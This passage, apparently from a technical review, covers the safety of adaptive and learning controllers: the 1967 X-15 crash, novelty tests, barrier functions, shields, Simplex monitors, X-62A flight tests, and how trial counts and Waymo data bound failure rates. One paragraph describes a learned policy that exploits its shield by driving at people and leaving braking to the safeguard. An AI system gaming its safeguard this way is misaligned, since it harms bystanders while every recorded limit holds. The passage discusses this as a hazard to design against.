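The limit in this example is 2. The MH-96 looked for the limit by raising the gain until a small, fast oscillation began, then holding the gain there, so the designers did not need to know the aircraft's aerodynamics precisely in advance. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) covers 65 flights and is largely favourable. During the return to the atmosphere, the hardest part of the flight, the adaptive controller damped unwanted motion much earlier than the fixed one did.

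But the method depended on measuring that small oscillation correctly, and NASA's report describes errors in both directions. Electrical noise looked like oscillation and drove the gain too low. Large signals, such as a strong command from the pilot, could fill the range of the electronics and hide a real oscillation, so the controller raised the gain instead of lowering it. The tail surfaces then swung at their maximum speed and could not keep up. Because the same surfaces controlled pitch and roll, a runaway correction in pitch could leave the pilot with no control of roll. This happened briefly on two flights.

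### The crash of November 1967

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took the third X-15 to 266,000 feet. According to Barshi, Statler and Orr's *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, the motor of a wingtip experiment began arcing a minute after launch and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. The nose drifted off course while ground control, which had no display of heading, told Adams things looked good. According to NASA's *Michael J. Adams*, the plane was 15 degrees off course by the top of the climb, and on the way down it went into a spin at five times the speed of sound.

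Adams got out of the spin at 118,000 feet, upside down and diving. Seven seconds later the MH-96 adaptive controller went into an oscillation that swung the tail surfaces to their limits at 26 degrees per second. The air was thickening, so the controller needed to lower its gain, but it didn't. After another 17 seconds the aircraft began to break up, and Adams was killed. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call this the only fatal aerospace accident involving an adaptive flight control system.

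NASA's accounts agree that the controller's oscillation destroyed the aircraft, but differ over how it got into a spin. According to NASA's biography of Adams, the accident board blamed a combination of distraction, a misread instrument and possible vertigo. The biography describes the backup controls as adequate. Barshi and colleagues conclude instead that Adams had no reliable control during the electrical disturbance, and find no evidence that disorientation affected the climb or the experimental manoeuvres. They put more weight on a cockpit instrument that showed different things in two modes, on managers who had not required environmental tests of the experiment, and on a ground team that failed to abort. They also say that Adams was supposed to switch off the MH-96 when he took manual control but apparently forgot, and that switching it off would probably have prevented the oscillation.

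Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, put more of the blame on the adaptive controller. They simulated the aircraft and the MH-96, representing the electrical fault as an 80 percent loss of effectiveness in one tail surface. The simulated plane drifted off course, spun and showed the same oscillation, and they conclude that the controller's gains were inadequate even though they could adapt. But the 80 percent loss was an assumption, and they worked without recorded data from the flight. Their simulation also failed to reproduce the excessive wing rocking or the recovery from the spin. The simulation shows that such a fault could have started the accident, but the explanation that several failures combined seems stronger. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, reach that conclusion using reconstructed flight data as well as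 simulation.

### What a crash can teach that a simulation can't

Coursey and colleagues could run every method five times and change one part at a time to see its effect. Experts were still arguing about the X-15's last flight nearly fifty years later because nobody can rerun it with the MH-96 switched off.

But an experiment contains only the faults that someone thought to include. The X-15 crash required an untested motor, a confusing display, a distracted pilot and a controller that reacted badly to saturated signals, a combination no one would have designed as a test. Simulation did help beforehand. Using a full-size working mock-up of the controls, NASA's engineers found that slack in the real mechanism let the gain climb too high, which made the pilot's stick shake, and they fixed the shaking. The simulator also showed that the tail surfaces could fail to keep up with large commands,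 but that problem remained in the aircraft.

The lessons drawn from an accident can also be narrow. The board's two main recommendations were a heading display for ground control and medical screening for vertigo. Neither concerned the self-adjusting controller, perhaps because the only X-15 that carried it had been destroyed.

### Surprises on purpose

DARPA's SAIL-ON programme tried to reproduce some of the surprise of an accident in a repeatable experiment. Each trial began with ordinary rounds of a game or recognition task. The evaluators then made an unannounced change and kept it in place. In chess, for example, rooks and bishops might swap starting positions, or captured pieces might return after a delay. A good conventional system faced the same rounds as a baseline. Holder and colleagues describe how the evaluators repeated trials with the change at different points and scored detection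 and recovery separately.

For detection, they counted the trials in which the system raised the alarm only after the change, how many rounds it took, and how often it gave a false alarm. For recovery, they used two ratios:

- Reaction = system's performance after the change ÷ baseline's performance before it
- Improvement = system's performance after the change ÷ (system's + baseline's performance after it)

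If the baseline wins 80 percent of games before the change and 40 percent after it, and the adaptive system wins 60 percent after it, the reaction score is 0.75 and the improvement score is 0.6. Both scores are needed because a system that wins 2 percent of games while the baseline wins 1 percent has an improvement score of 0.67, although both systems have collapsed. The evaluators also calculated the scores over the first tenth of the rounds after the change. Early performance matters for physical systems such as the X-15, which had only seconds to adapt.

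The programme ran three major evaluations, and by the end each system had to handle eight types of novelty in three domains and a separate military one. Holder and colleagues report that recovery did not depend directly on accurate detection. The systems mentioned earlier that coped without adapting did not need to notice the change. Being able to describe the change did not significantly help systems adapt either. This complicates efforts to make robots safe by having them recognise unfamiliar situations, because recognition is useful only if it leads to a suitable response, such as handing control to a simpler fallback.

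These scores would miss several of the failures above. They compare performance before and after a change, but the original conditions never return, so a system that had completely forgotten them would score just as well. They also measure performance as accuracy or games won, so a collision would count only if it made the system lose the game. A version for physical robots could bring the old conditions back without warning at the end of each trial and count each time the robot exceeds a safety limit during the trial.

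## Proofs of safety and safeguards at run time

A safeguard can automatically switch off a controller that has become dangerous, which the X-15's pilot apparently forgot to do. Nobody can prove much about how a large neural network will behave, and if the network keeps learning, any proof would stop applying at the next update. But engineers can prove something about a small program that limits what the network can make the machine do. That proof still applies after every update to the network, as long as the program stays the same and the proof's assumptions about the world still hold.

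### Safe sets and barrier functions

Suppose a robot drives straight towards a wall. It is d metres away, moving at speed v, and can brake at a metres per second squared. If it brakes as hard as it can, it stops after v²/2a metres, so it can avoid the wall only while

d ≥ v²/2a

A robot moving towards a wall at 2 m/s with maximum braking of 2 m/s² needs 1 metre to stop. Its safe set is the combinations of distance and speed from which it can stop before hitting the wall. The robot can be outside this set without having touched anything. If it is half a metre from the wall at 2 m/s, it will hit the wall at 1.4 m/s even at full braking.

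*Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an overview of the theory, calls a system safe if it never leaves such a set once it has started inside. The technical name for this property is forward invariance. To enforce it, engineers use a barrier function, written h, which is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. For the robot, h = d − v²/2a, the distance it would have to spare if it braked hard now. At every moment, the robot may choose only actions that satisfy

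rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a positive number that the designer picks. When the robot has a lot of distance to spare, it may use it up quickly, and at the edge of the set it may use up none. The proof rests on the fact that a quantity that never loses more than a fixed proportion of itself per second can get closer and closer to zero but can't go below it.

For this robot, the rule limits acceleration to at most a × (αh/v − 1). With α at 1 per second and the robot moving at 2 m/s, the limits are as follows.

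| Distance to wall | Distance to spare (h) | What the robot may do |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 4 m | Speed up at 2 m/s² or less |
| 3 m | 2 m | Hold its speed or slow down |
| 2 m | 1 m | Brake at 1 m/s² or harder |
| 1 m | 0 m | Brake at the full 2 m/s² |

Full braking satisfies the rule everywhere in the set, because the distance to the wall and the stopping distance then shrink at the same rate. The robot therefore always has at least one permitted action, which the safety guarantee requires.

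The proof also depends on the value of a. On a wet floor where the robot can brake at only 1 m/s², it needs 2 metres to stop from 2 m/s. If 1.5 metres was proved enough on a dry floor, a robot that started braking at that distance on the wet floor would hit the wall at 1 m/s with its brakes fully on.

### How the guarantee survives learning

A program that applies this rule can sit between the policy and the motors. It passes on permitted actions and replaces any other action with the nearest permitted one. *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2019) states the underlying theorem that any controller that always picks permitted actions keeps the system in its safe set, provided that a small change in the situation never causes a sudden jump in the action. The theorem doesn't depend on how the controller was trained or what reward it had.

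*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses a related theorem that allows the controller to change during operation, even abruptly at separate moments. A robot could therefore receive a new version of its policy halfway across a room without weakening the guarantee.

A limit enforced outside the network can't be lost when the task changes, unlike the simulated arm's care with the mug. A robot could forget everything it had learned and still not hit the wall, though it might fail to reach the door. But somebody has to write the limit as a formula and predict how each action affects it, which is easy for a wall and harder for a mug that the arm might knock with its elbow.

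### Checking actions one at a time

A shield is a checker that replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. Engineers can build one from a formula, such as a barrier function, or by listing the possible situations. For example, they could divide the courtyard into squares and assume that the robot and a pedestrian each move at most one square per step. A program marks every situation in which the two share a square. It then marks every situation in which the pedestrian could bring about a marked one whatever the robot did, and repeats this step until it finds no more. During operation, the shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked situation.

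This procedure catches dangers several steps away. For example, a robot in a dead end has no way out if someone walks in after it, so the shield keeps the robot from entering, even though entering is not itself a collision.

However, the list quickly becomes too long. A courtyard of 100 by 100 squares has 10,000 positions for the robot and 10,000 for the pedestrian, which makes 100 million situations. A second pedestrian raises that to a trillion. Model predictive shielding avoids the list by simulating each action just before the robot takes it, followed by a safe backup manoeuvre such as stopping. It permits the action only if the backup would succeed.

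Every shield needs a model that includes everything the surroundings might do, sensors that locate the robot correctly, and at least one safe action in every situation the shield permits. The first condition fails if the model assumes that pedestrians only walk and one of them runs.

A shield can also cause the policy to learn the wrong thing. Suppose the policy proposes driving at a person and the shield brakes instead. If the training data pairs the proposed action with the harmless result, the policy learns that driving at people is harmless. The system should record the action the robot actually took, and should probably penalize the policy when the shield intervenes.

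### Widening the safe set with data

A robot can also begin with a small safe set and enlarge it as it collects measurements, a method known as safe exploration. Suppose the courtyard robot's braking ability on stone is unknown. The engineers cautiously assume that it can brake at 0.5 m/s² or better, so it must allow 4 metres to stop from 2 m/s. At 0.5 m/s it must allow only 25 centimetres, so it can safely test its brakes at that speed. If the tests show, after an allowance for measurement error, that it can brake at 1.6 m/s² or better, the stopping distance it must allow at 2 m/s falls from 4 metres to 1.25. The robot can then drive faster near walls, having learned this without risking a crash.

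This method relies on several assumptions:

- The starting assumption must be cautious enough to be true.
- The measurement errors must stay within a known limit.
- Results must carry over to other places and speeds by a known amount, for instance because grip changes by no more than 0.1 m/s² per metre. A patch of ice with a sharp edge violates this.
- The floor must not change after the tests. If it rains overnight and braking falls to 1 m/s², the robot needs 2 metres but still allows itself 1.25.

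The last assumption is the hardest to meet in an open environment. Engineers can let old measurements expire, so the robot goes back to its cautious assumption each morning and tests its brakes again. This takes time every day, even when nothing has changed.

### The Simplex design

The Simplex design has three parts: a learner that hasn't been proved safe, a simple controller that has, and a monitor that switches from the learner to the simple controller when the system gets close to a limit. Zheng and colleagues make it the run-time layer of their proposed assurance scheme. Engineers need to prove that the simple controller can recover from any situation in which the monitor might switch to it, but they don't need such a proof for the learner.

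Switching takes time, and the learner may do something dangerous in the meantime. Suppose the robot is moving at 2 m/s and the switch takes 0.2 seconds. The learner might accelerate at 2 m/s² throughout, reaching 2.4 m/s and covering 0.44 metres. From that speed the robot needs another 1.44 metres to stop. So the monitor has to act by the time the robot is 1.88 metres from the wall, nearly twice the distance in the original formula.

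The barrier rule limits the learner gradually, whereas a Simplex monitor takes control away all at once. Singletary and colleagues blend the two commands instead:

command = (1 − λ) × learner's or pilot's command + λ × backup command

Here λ is close to 0 well inside the safe set and rises to 1 at its edge, so the pilot or learner has less influence closer to the edge.

### Robots that learn behind a safeguard

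Mao, Cai and Sha (2025), in *Real-DRL*, built a Simplex system in which the simple controller also acts as a teacher. When the robot reaches a boundary set inside the real limit, the teacher takes over, updates a simple physics model with the latest sensor readings and works out how to steer the robot back. The learner then trains on recordings of these rescues as well as on its own attempts. *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments* (2025) describes an earlier version of this system.

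In an indoor test, a four-legged robot that had trained in a simulator at 0.6 m/s continued learning on a real floor at 0.35 m/s. After 20 15-second episodes, the experimenters switched the teacher off, and the learner stayed safe without it. With the teacher on, the robot also stayed within its limits when they kicked it, pushed it from the side and dropped a load of about four pounds on its back. These were video demonstrations, so they show that the system can survive such shocks but not how often it does.

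Mao and colleagues also compared methods in a simulation of rough ground with unexpected ice. After 4,500 episodes of learning, their robot completed the course in 45.3 seconds, against 55.5 seconds for the teacher alone, and used 19 percent less energy. The robots using four other methods all fell or collided. Two of those methods had their own physics-based fallback, and Mao and colleagues argue that such fallbacks fail when the physics model no longer matches the ground. But they report only one outcome for each method, which is weak evidence for ranking the methods.

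Cai, Mao and Lebiere (2026), in *Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments*, applied the idea in real forests. Their system, CogRun, runs entirely on the robot's onboard computer, so it doesn't need a wireless connection. A fixed controller takes over if the robot comes within 1.2 metres of an obstacle or its body height strays more than 15 centimetres from the normal 30. As the robot approaches these limits, CogRun also gives less weight to the learner's own command and more to actions that the fixed controller took in similar situations.

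On a forest path of packed dirt and rounded stones, each system made 20 consecutive trips while learning to steer from camera images.

| System | Lost balance | Collided | Entered a dead zone | Completed the trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogRun | 0 | 0 | 1 | 19 |
| Real-DRL | 7 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Model predictive shielding | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |

A dead zone is somewhere the robot can get into but can't cope with, such as a hole covered in leaves.

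Real-DRL has a safety theorem, but its robot still lost its balance on seven of 20 trips. Two of CogRun's three developers also developed Real-DRL, so they presumably ran it competently. The theorem assumes that the physics model's error stays below a known limit, and loose stones probably pushed the error above that limit.

CogRun used the same kind of physics-based controller as Real-DRL to keep its balance, so a better guarantee does not explain its success. Most likely, its learner stayed further away from situations that needed a rescue. Cai and colleagues also moved the robot to two other paths after five episodes and report that it kept learning safely, but they give no counts for those paths.

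### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A is a modified F-16 fighter that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to try out experimental controllers. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, AI agents piloted it on 12 test flights in December 2022 and practised air combat against simulated opponents.

According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, the safeguard is a system from the late 1990s that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft gets close to one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a human safety pilot. This is the Simplex design, with a person as the last stage. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, says things still look bad for a moment after a trip and then slowly improve. The engineers installed new computers for the AI agents but left the safety trips alone.

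The aircraft is probably the best physical example of a safeguard that stayed the same while the policy it constrained changed. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 flights. According to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*, engineers retrained the AI daily and loaded the new version for the next morning. An official quoted by AFRL says the trip system made this possible, because the team could update an agent and fly it again within hours.

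By September 2023 the agents were dogfighting a crewed F-16, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls these the first such tests in the air. The safety pilots could disengage the AI at any time, and Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights. He doesn't report the number of automatic trips, which would better show how often the agents approached a limit.

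Flight tests also showed where simulation was wrong. A team member quoted in DARPA (2023) said the first flights had no major problems but differed from the simulated results. The agents learned between flights, not during them, and engineers checked each version. Lockheed Martin is working towards learning in flight. Its *Skunk Works® Demos Revolutionary Adaptive Flight Control* describes an adaptive controller, already tested on the X-62A, whose next version will correct its errors as it flies.

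### Barrier functions on a fighter jet

The safety trips rely on decades of engineering and testing, while the barrier method offers a mathematical guarantee. Singletary and colleagues put it on the same aircraft in September 2024. Their backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn, which a program simulated at each moment from the aircraft's current state. If the aircraft could complete the turn without crossing any limit, the state was in the safe set.

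A human pilot then tried to break the system's limits. The limits included an altitude floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, a boundary on the map and a range of 0.2 to 4 g for the force on the pilot. The system passed all 14 test points over five flights. In one test, the pilot tried for ten minutes.

The altitude and boundary limits held throughout, but the force on the pilot exceeded its limit several times, by fractions of a g. The program kept its commands within 4 g and assumed that the aircraft would follow them without overshooting, but the real aircraft overshot. The program's designers could have prevented this with a safety margin or a more detailed model of the aircraft.

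None of these flights used the barrier method to constrain a learned pilot. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) did so in simulation, using a model of the X-62A and a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) used small drones to mimic spacecraft movements and found that a run-time safeguard kept a neural network safe even though the network had not been trained for safety. In EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, the Test Pilot School says it tested safety rules for autonomous agents on the real X-62A in April 2026, but the release gives no results.

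### Safety nets for collision advice

When a system is frozen and has few inputs, engineers can sometimes check every case. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports such a check for simplified versions of ACAS X, a system that advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft. ACAS X takes its advice from a table that is hundreds of gigabytes in raw form, while a current flight computer may have 512 megabytes of memory.

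A neural network can learn the table and store it in far less space, but it gets some entries wrong. The safety net is a second, small table of those entries:

1. After training, a program runs the network on every point of the original table.
2. Wherever the network's advice differs, the program stores the correct advice in the small table.
3. In flight, the computer looks in the small table first, and uses the network only if it finds nothing there.

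If the original table had a million entries and the network got 3 percent of them wrong, the small table would need 30,000 entries. Christensen and colleagues found networks that were right on at least 97 percent of the data. Together, the network and the small table were almost a thousand times smaller than the original for horizontal advice and more than ten times smaller for vertical advice, and they agreed with the original at every point.

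The study was done on computers, with no flight test. The check covered every point on a grid but not the space between grid points, where real aircraft also fly. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier study that covered continuous regions, but only for fixed speeds and a single value of the time to closest approach.

Unlike a barrier, a safety net works for only one version of the network. Retraining changes which entries the network gets wrong, so engineers would have to run the whole check again. That is practical for a table, and could suit a system that learns in batches. It isn't practical for a robot that learns from camera images, because nobody can list all possible images. The safety net also guarantees only that the network agrees with the table, so any bad advice in the table remains.

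### When the model is wrong

Critics object that these guarantees apply to a model of the system rather than to the real world, where accidents happen. The results above support this objection. The fighter exceeded its g-limits because of a simplified model, and the robot controlled by Real-DRL fell over in a forest despite the method's safety theorem. *Control Barrier Functions* warns that noise and modelling errors might push a system out of its safe set.

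Defenders reply that engineers can quantify the error and allow for it. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system still stays inside a slightly larger set. For the robot and the wall, suppose disturbances can make h fall up to 0.2 metres per second faster than the model predicts. With α at 1 per second, h can drop no lower than −0.2 metres, because at that point the rule requires h to rise by at least 0.2 metres per second, which cancels the disturbance. The engineers can therefore treat the wall as 20 centimetres closer than it is.

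This works for errors that somebody has bounded. Nobody measured the forest path in advance, so any bound on it was a guess. Real-DRL tries to address this by comparing the robot's actual movement with the model's prediction and correcting for the difference as the robot moves. The courtyard robot could do the same with its brakes. If it commands a deceleration of 0.5 m/s² and measures 0.3, something has changed. But it can detect this only by braking, so if the first hard stop of the day is an emergency, it will detect the change too late. Regular gentle test stops would help.

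Errors in perception are harder to allow for. If the camera system reports a wall at 3 metres when it is at 1, the robot will hit the wall even though the barrier calculation is correct. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, consider it infeasible to verify a camera and its neural network formally. For an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway, they leave both out and analyse the rest of the system. They first check that the aircraft would stay on the taxiway if its network always reported the correct position. Then they calculate every sequence of reports, right or wrong, that is guaranteed to keep it on the taxiway.

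That list can serve as a run-time monitor. The monitor doesn't need the aircraft's true position, because the reports determine the steering commands, and the model of the aircraft determines where those commands lead. It stops the aircraft at the first report that could make it leave the taxiway. Safety then depends on the model of the aircraft instead of the network, and the model is much easier to test. But because the monitor has only the reports, it must also stop the aircraft in many cases where nothing is wrong.

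### What caution costs

Engineers can make almost any guarantee hold by assuming the worst, but this makes the robot slow. Suppose the courtyard robot has to cross 60 metres, and people can step out from behind benches 1.5 metres ahead of it. It must then go slowly enough to stop within 1.5 metres.

| Braking assumed | Top speed | Time to cross |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² (dry) | 2.4 m/s | 24 seconds |
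| 1 m/s² (wet) | 1.7 m/s | 35 seconds |
| 0.2 m/s² (ice) | 0.8 m/s | 77 seconds |

If the robot always allows for ice, it can't meet its requirement to cross within sixty seconds, even in July. Allowing only for wet stone lets it meet the requirement all year, but leaves it without a safety guarantee in a frost. Measuring the grip lets it go faster on dry days, so learning can make up some of the time lost to caution.

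Safeguards also limited performance in experiments. The cautious controller in Mao and colleagues' simulation took 22 percent longer than the learner it protected. On the fighter, the barrier program began to intervene well before the aircraft reached the altitude floor, and when the pilot kept pushing against the limits, the aircraft bobbed up and down. The designers could have reduced the bobbing by taking more control away from the pilot, but chose not to. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) explains that the X-62A's safety trips also keep experiments inside a smaller range of flight conditions than the aircraft can handle.

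In a crowd, cautious assumptions can make it impossible to guarantee that a robot will never collide with anyone. If people may walk in any direction, one of them can always walk into the robot, whatever it does. Engineers usually accept a weaker guarantee, for example that the robot will have stopped before anyone touches it.

### Harms that nobody wrote down as limits

Barriers, shields and monitors enforce only the limits that someone has specified. CogRun's limits were a distance from obstacles and a range of body heights. Its one failure in 20 trips involved a dead zone, which neither limit covers.

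The same action can also be trivial in one place and serious in another. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, gives the example of a robot that spills water. The spill hardly matters in a laboratory, but it could cause a fall in the home of someone who needs assistance. A limit on spilling would have to depend on who lives there. The report adds that a system can meet a formal definition of safety while the people around it still feel unsafe.

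A safeguard can itself cause harm. The courtyard robot's backup is to stop, but it can stop in front of a fire exit without breaking any limit on speed or distance. If several robots stop there for the same reason, they block the exit completely. Stopping is also the wrong backup for a robot that is helping someone out of a chair, and it isn't available to an aircraft.

A learner may also come to rely on its safeguard. If the learner is rewarded only for speed and the shield always brakes in time, the quickest policy is to drive at people and leave the braking to the shield. Nobody gets hurt, but people stop crossing the courtyard. Cai and colleagues discourage this by subtracting points whenever the fixed controller steps in. This trains the learner to stay within the limits they chose, but has no effect on other harms.

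The monitor's log can't reveal a missing limit, because no violation is recorded. Finding one requires studying what happened while every limit held, through complaints, video of ordinary crossings and conversations with people who now walk a longer route.

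## What can be concluded from counting trials

When no proof covers how a robot will behave on the real floor, engineers can run it many times and count its failures. They can then use the count to make a statistical claim about its reliability, but that claim is often much weaker than a record with no failures suggests.

### No failures so far

Suppose the courtyard robot has made 300 crossings without a fall. If it falls with probability p on each crossing, independently of the others, the chance of this record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. If p is 1 percent, this chance is about 0.05, which statisticians by convention treat as low enough to rule out fall rates of 1 percent or more.

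For n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on p is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it, for more than 30 trials, to surgeons who read that an operation has a complication rate of zero. With 20 trials, the rule gives an upper limit of 15 percent on the failure rate, and the exact equation gives 13.9 percent. For 20 successes in 20 attempts, *Physical AI* gives a success rate of at least 83.2 percent, which means a failure rate of at most 16.8 percent. This limit is slightly more cautious because it comes from a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5 percent chance of error at each end.

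The result is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it, since a robot that never falls would also have a clean record after 300 crossings. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* objects that the rule's pessimism builds up when people combine several limits. If a delivery consists of a crossing and a door, and the robot has done each 300 times without failing, adding the two 1 percent limits gives 2 percent. But a robot with a combined failure rate of 2 percent would almost never get through all 600 trials without failing, and the correct 95 percent limit for the whole delivery is about 1 percent.

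### Two failures in 120

After the 96 robots in the fleet trial had practised packing phones, their policy succeeded in 118 of 120 test attempts. The observed failure rate is 1.7 percent. To find the highest true rate that fits this result, we look for the p at which two or fewer failures would happen only 2.5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)¹²⁰ + 120p(1 − p)¹¹⁹ + 7,140p²(1 − p)¹¹⁸ = 0.025

The three terms are the chances of no failures, one failure and two failures, and the solution is 5.9 percent, the upper limit. The lower limit is 0.2 percent, the true rate at which two or more failures would happen only 2.5 percent of the time. So the policy might fail as rarely as once in 500 attempts or as often as once in 17. The fleet trial's charts use the Wilson interval, a common approximation, which here runs from 0.5 to 5.9 percent.

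That is precise enough to show that practice helped, but not to distinguish between settings that perform similarly. In a version of the trial with 16 robots, *Learning from Fleet Experience* reports 104 successes with the chosen setting for how long the system remembers past failures, and 99 with a longer setting. More than a third of the time, two equally good settings would differ by five or more successes.

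*Physical AI* calculates that a test needs about 356 independent trials of each policy to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between a 60 percent and a 70 percent success rate. Many robot papers use far fewer. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, ran ten attempts per task, which leaves an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50 percent. It therefore compares policies only on their totals across tasks, and recommends at least 100 attempts for any claim about a single task. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, quotes a warning that many robotics papers may be measuring noise. It also notes that RoboArena, a comparison with thousands of rollouts at seven institutions, reports no confidence intervals.

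### Why 120 trials can count for fewer

All these calculations assume independent trials, but the 120 phone-packing attempts came from two robots, 60 on each. Any peculiarity of one robot, such as a slightly misaligned camera, affects all of its attempts.

Statisticians adjust for this with an effective number of trials:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of trials on each robot, and ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between robots. If ρ is only 0.05, the 120 attempts are equivalent to 120/3.95, or about 30, independent attempts. They would be equivalent to about 77 if they were spread over ten robots.

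Two robots are too few to measure ρ well. In the final phone test, each robot succeeded 59 times out of 60, so the test showed no difference between them. In an earlier test of phone charging, one policy succeeded 43 times on one robot and 28 times on the other, the widest gap of any policy in that trial. Even identical results on two robots are weak evidence about a fleet, because if one robot in ten had a fault that made the policy useless on it, two robots picked at random would both be sound 81 percent of the time.

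The right thing to count depends on the claim. For a claim about unfamiliar objects, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* recommends counting the objects, however many times the robot handled each one. In the fleet trial's shirt-folding test, each robot made 20 attempts in a row with each of three colours, so the test has a sample of three for claims about shirts in general. Similarly, a thousand crossings of one courtyard give a sample of one for claims about courtyards in general. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated factory benchmark, applies the same reasoning to time. Its robots do several jobs in a run without a reset, so an early mistake can spoil a later job, and the sample size is the number of runs. The usual statistical corrections for this dependence can be unreliable when there are only a few runs.

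A frozen policy, meaning a learned model that no longer changes, gives the same answer whenever it receives the same input, so if it gets an input wrong once, it gets that input wrong every time. Its failure rate is therefore the share of inputs it gets wrong, weighted by how often they occur, as Pai (2025) explains for aircraft in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. If the courtyard robot always slips on clear ice and never otherwise, the same policy might fail on 1 percent of crossings in a mild winter and 20 percent in a hard one, so a count from the mild winter doesn't give the failure rate for the hard one.

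### Rare harms and the 275 million miles

The rarer the harm, the more trials it takes to rule it out. Aviation authorities allow "minor" failures up to once in 1,000 flight hours, and by the rule of three it would take 3,000 hours without a failure to show that a system meets this limit. Pai's example is a learned detector that spots No Entry signs while an aircraft is taxiing. Its share of the allowance is 2 failures in 10,000 flights, and it would take 15,000 flights without a failure to show that the detector meets that limit.

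Deaths on the road are far rarer. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles a company would need to drive to show that its cars kill no more often than human drivers. Americans were then dying at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour about twelve and a half years. Google's self-driving fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time. To estimate the death rate to within 20 percent, a company would have to observe about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not establish safety before release by test driving alone.

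Butler and Finelli, and Littlewood and Strigini, had made the same argument for aerospace software almost a quarter of a century earlier. Ladkin (2025) complained in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, part of an exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, that the calculation did not mention them.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, nearly the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated in 2016. That does not settle the question of deaths. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistical comparison and does not publish one, and the 275 million figure assumes that no one dies. A news report, *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was killed by another car. If that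 death counts, as it does in statistics that ignore fault, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

### Driverless cars against human drivers

Injuries are common enough to compare. Two recent comparisons are Waymo's own and *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). The rates are crashes per million miles.

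| Comparison | Driverless miles | Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | About 50 million | Serious enough to report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
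| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | About 50 million | Any injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |

Waymo vehicles had about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance cannot explain a gap that size, so the debate is about whether the Waymo and human figures are comparable.

Waymo has to report almost any contact to the federal government, while people often don't report a scraped bumper to anyone. To make the counts comparable, Teoh and colleagues read the account of each Waymo incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They acknowledge that these judgements were subjective. They kept 22 percent of 736 crashes, and 64 of those they kept involved cars with no human driver. They compared these with 900,509 police-reported crashes in about 222 billion miles of human driving in the same areas. The driverless cars' crash rate per mile was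 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95 percent interval from 0.25 to 0.40.

Waymo instead compares only more serious outcomes. Its benchmark is human crashes on surface streets in the counties where it operates. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury figures to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper, applied this approach to the first 56.7 million miles.

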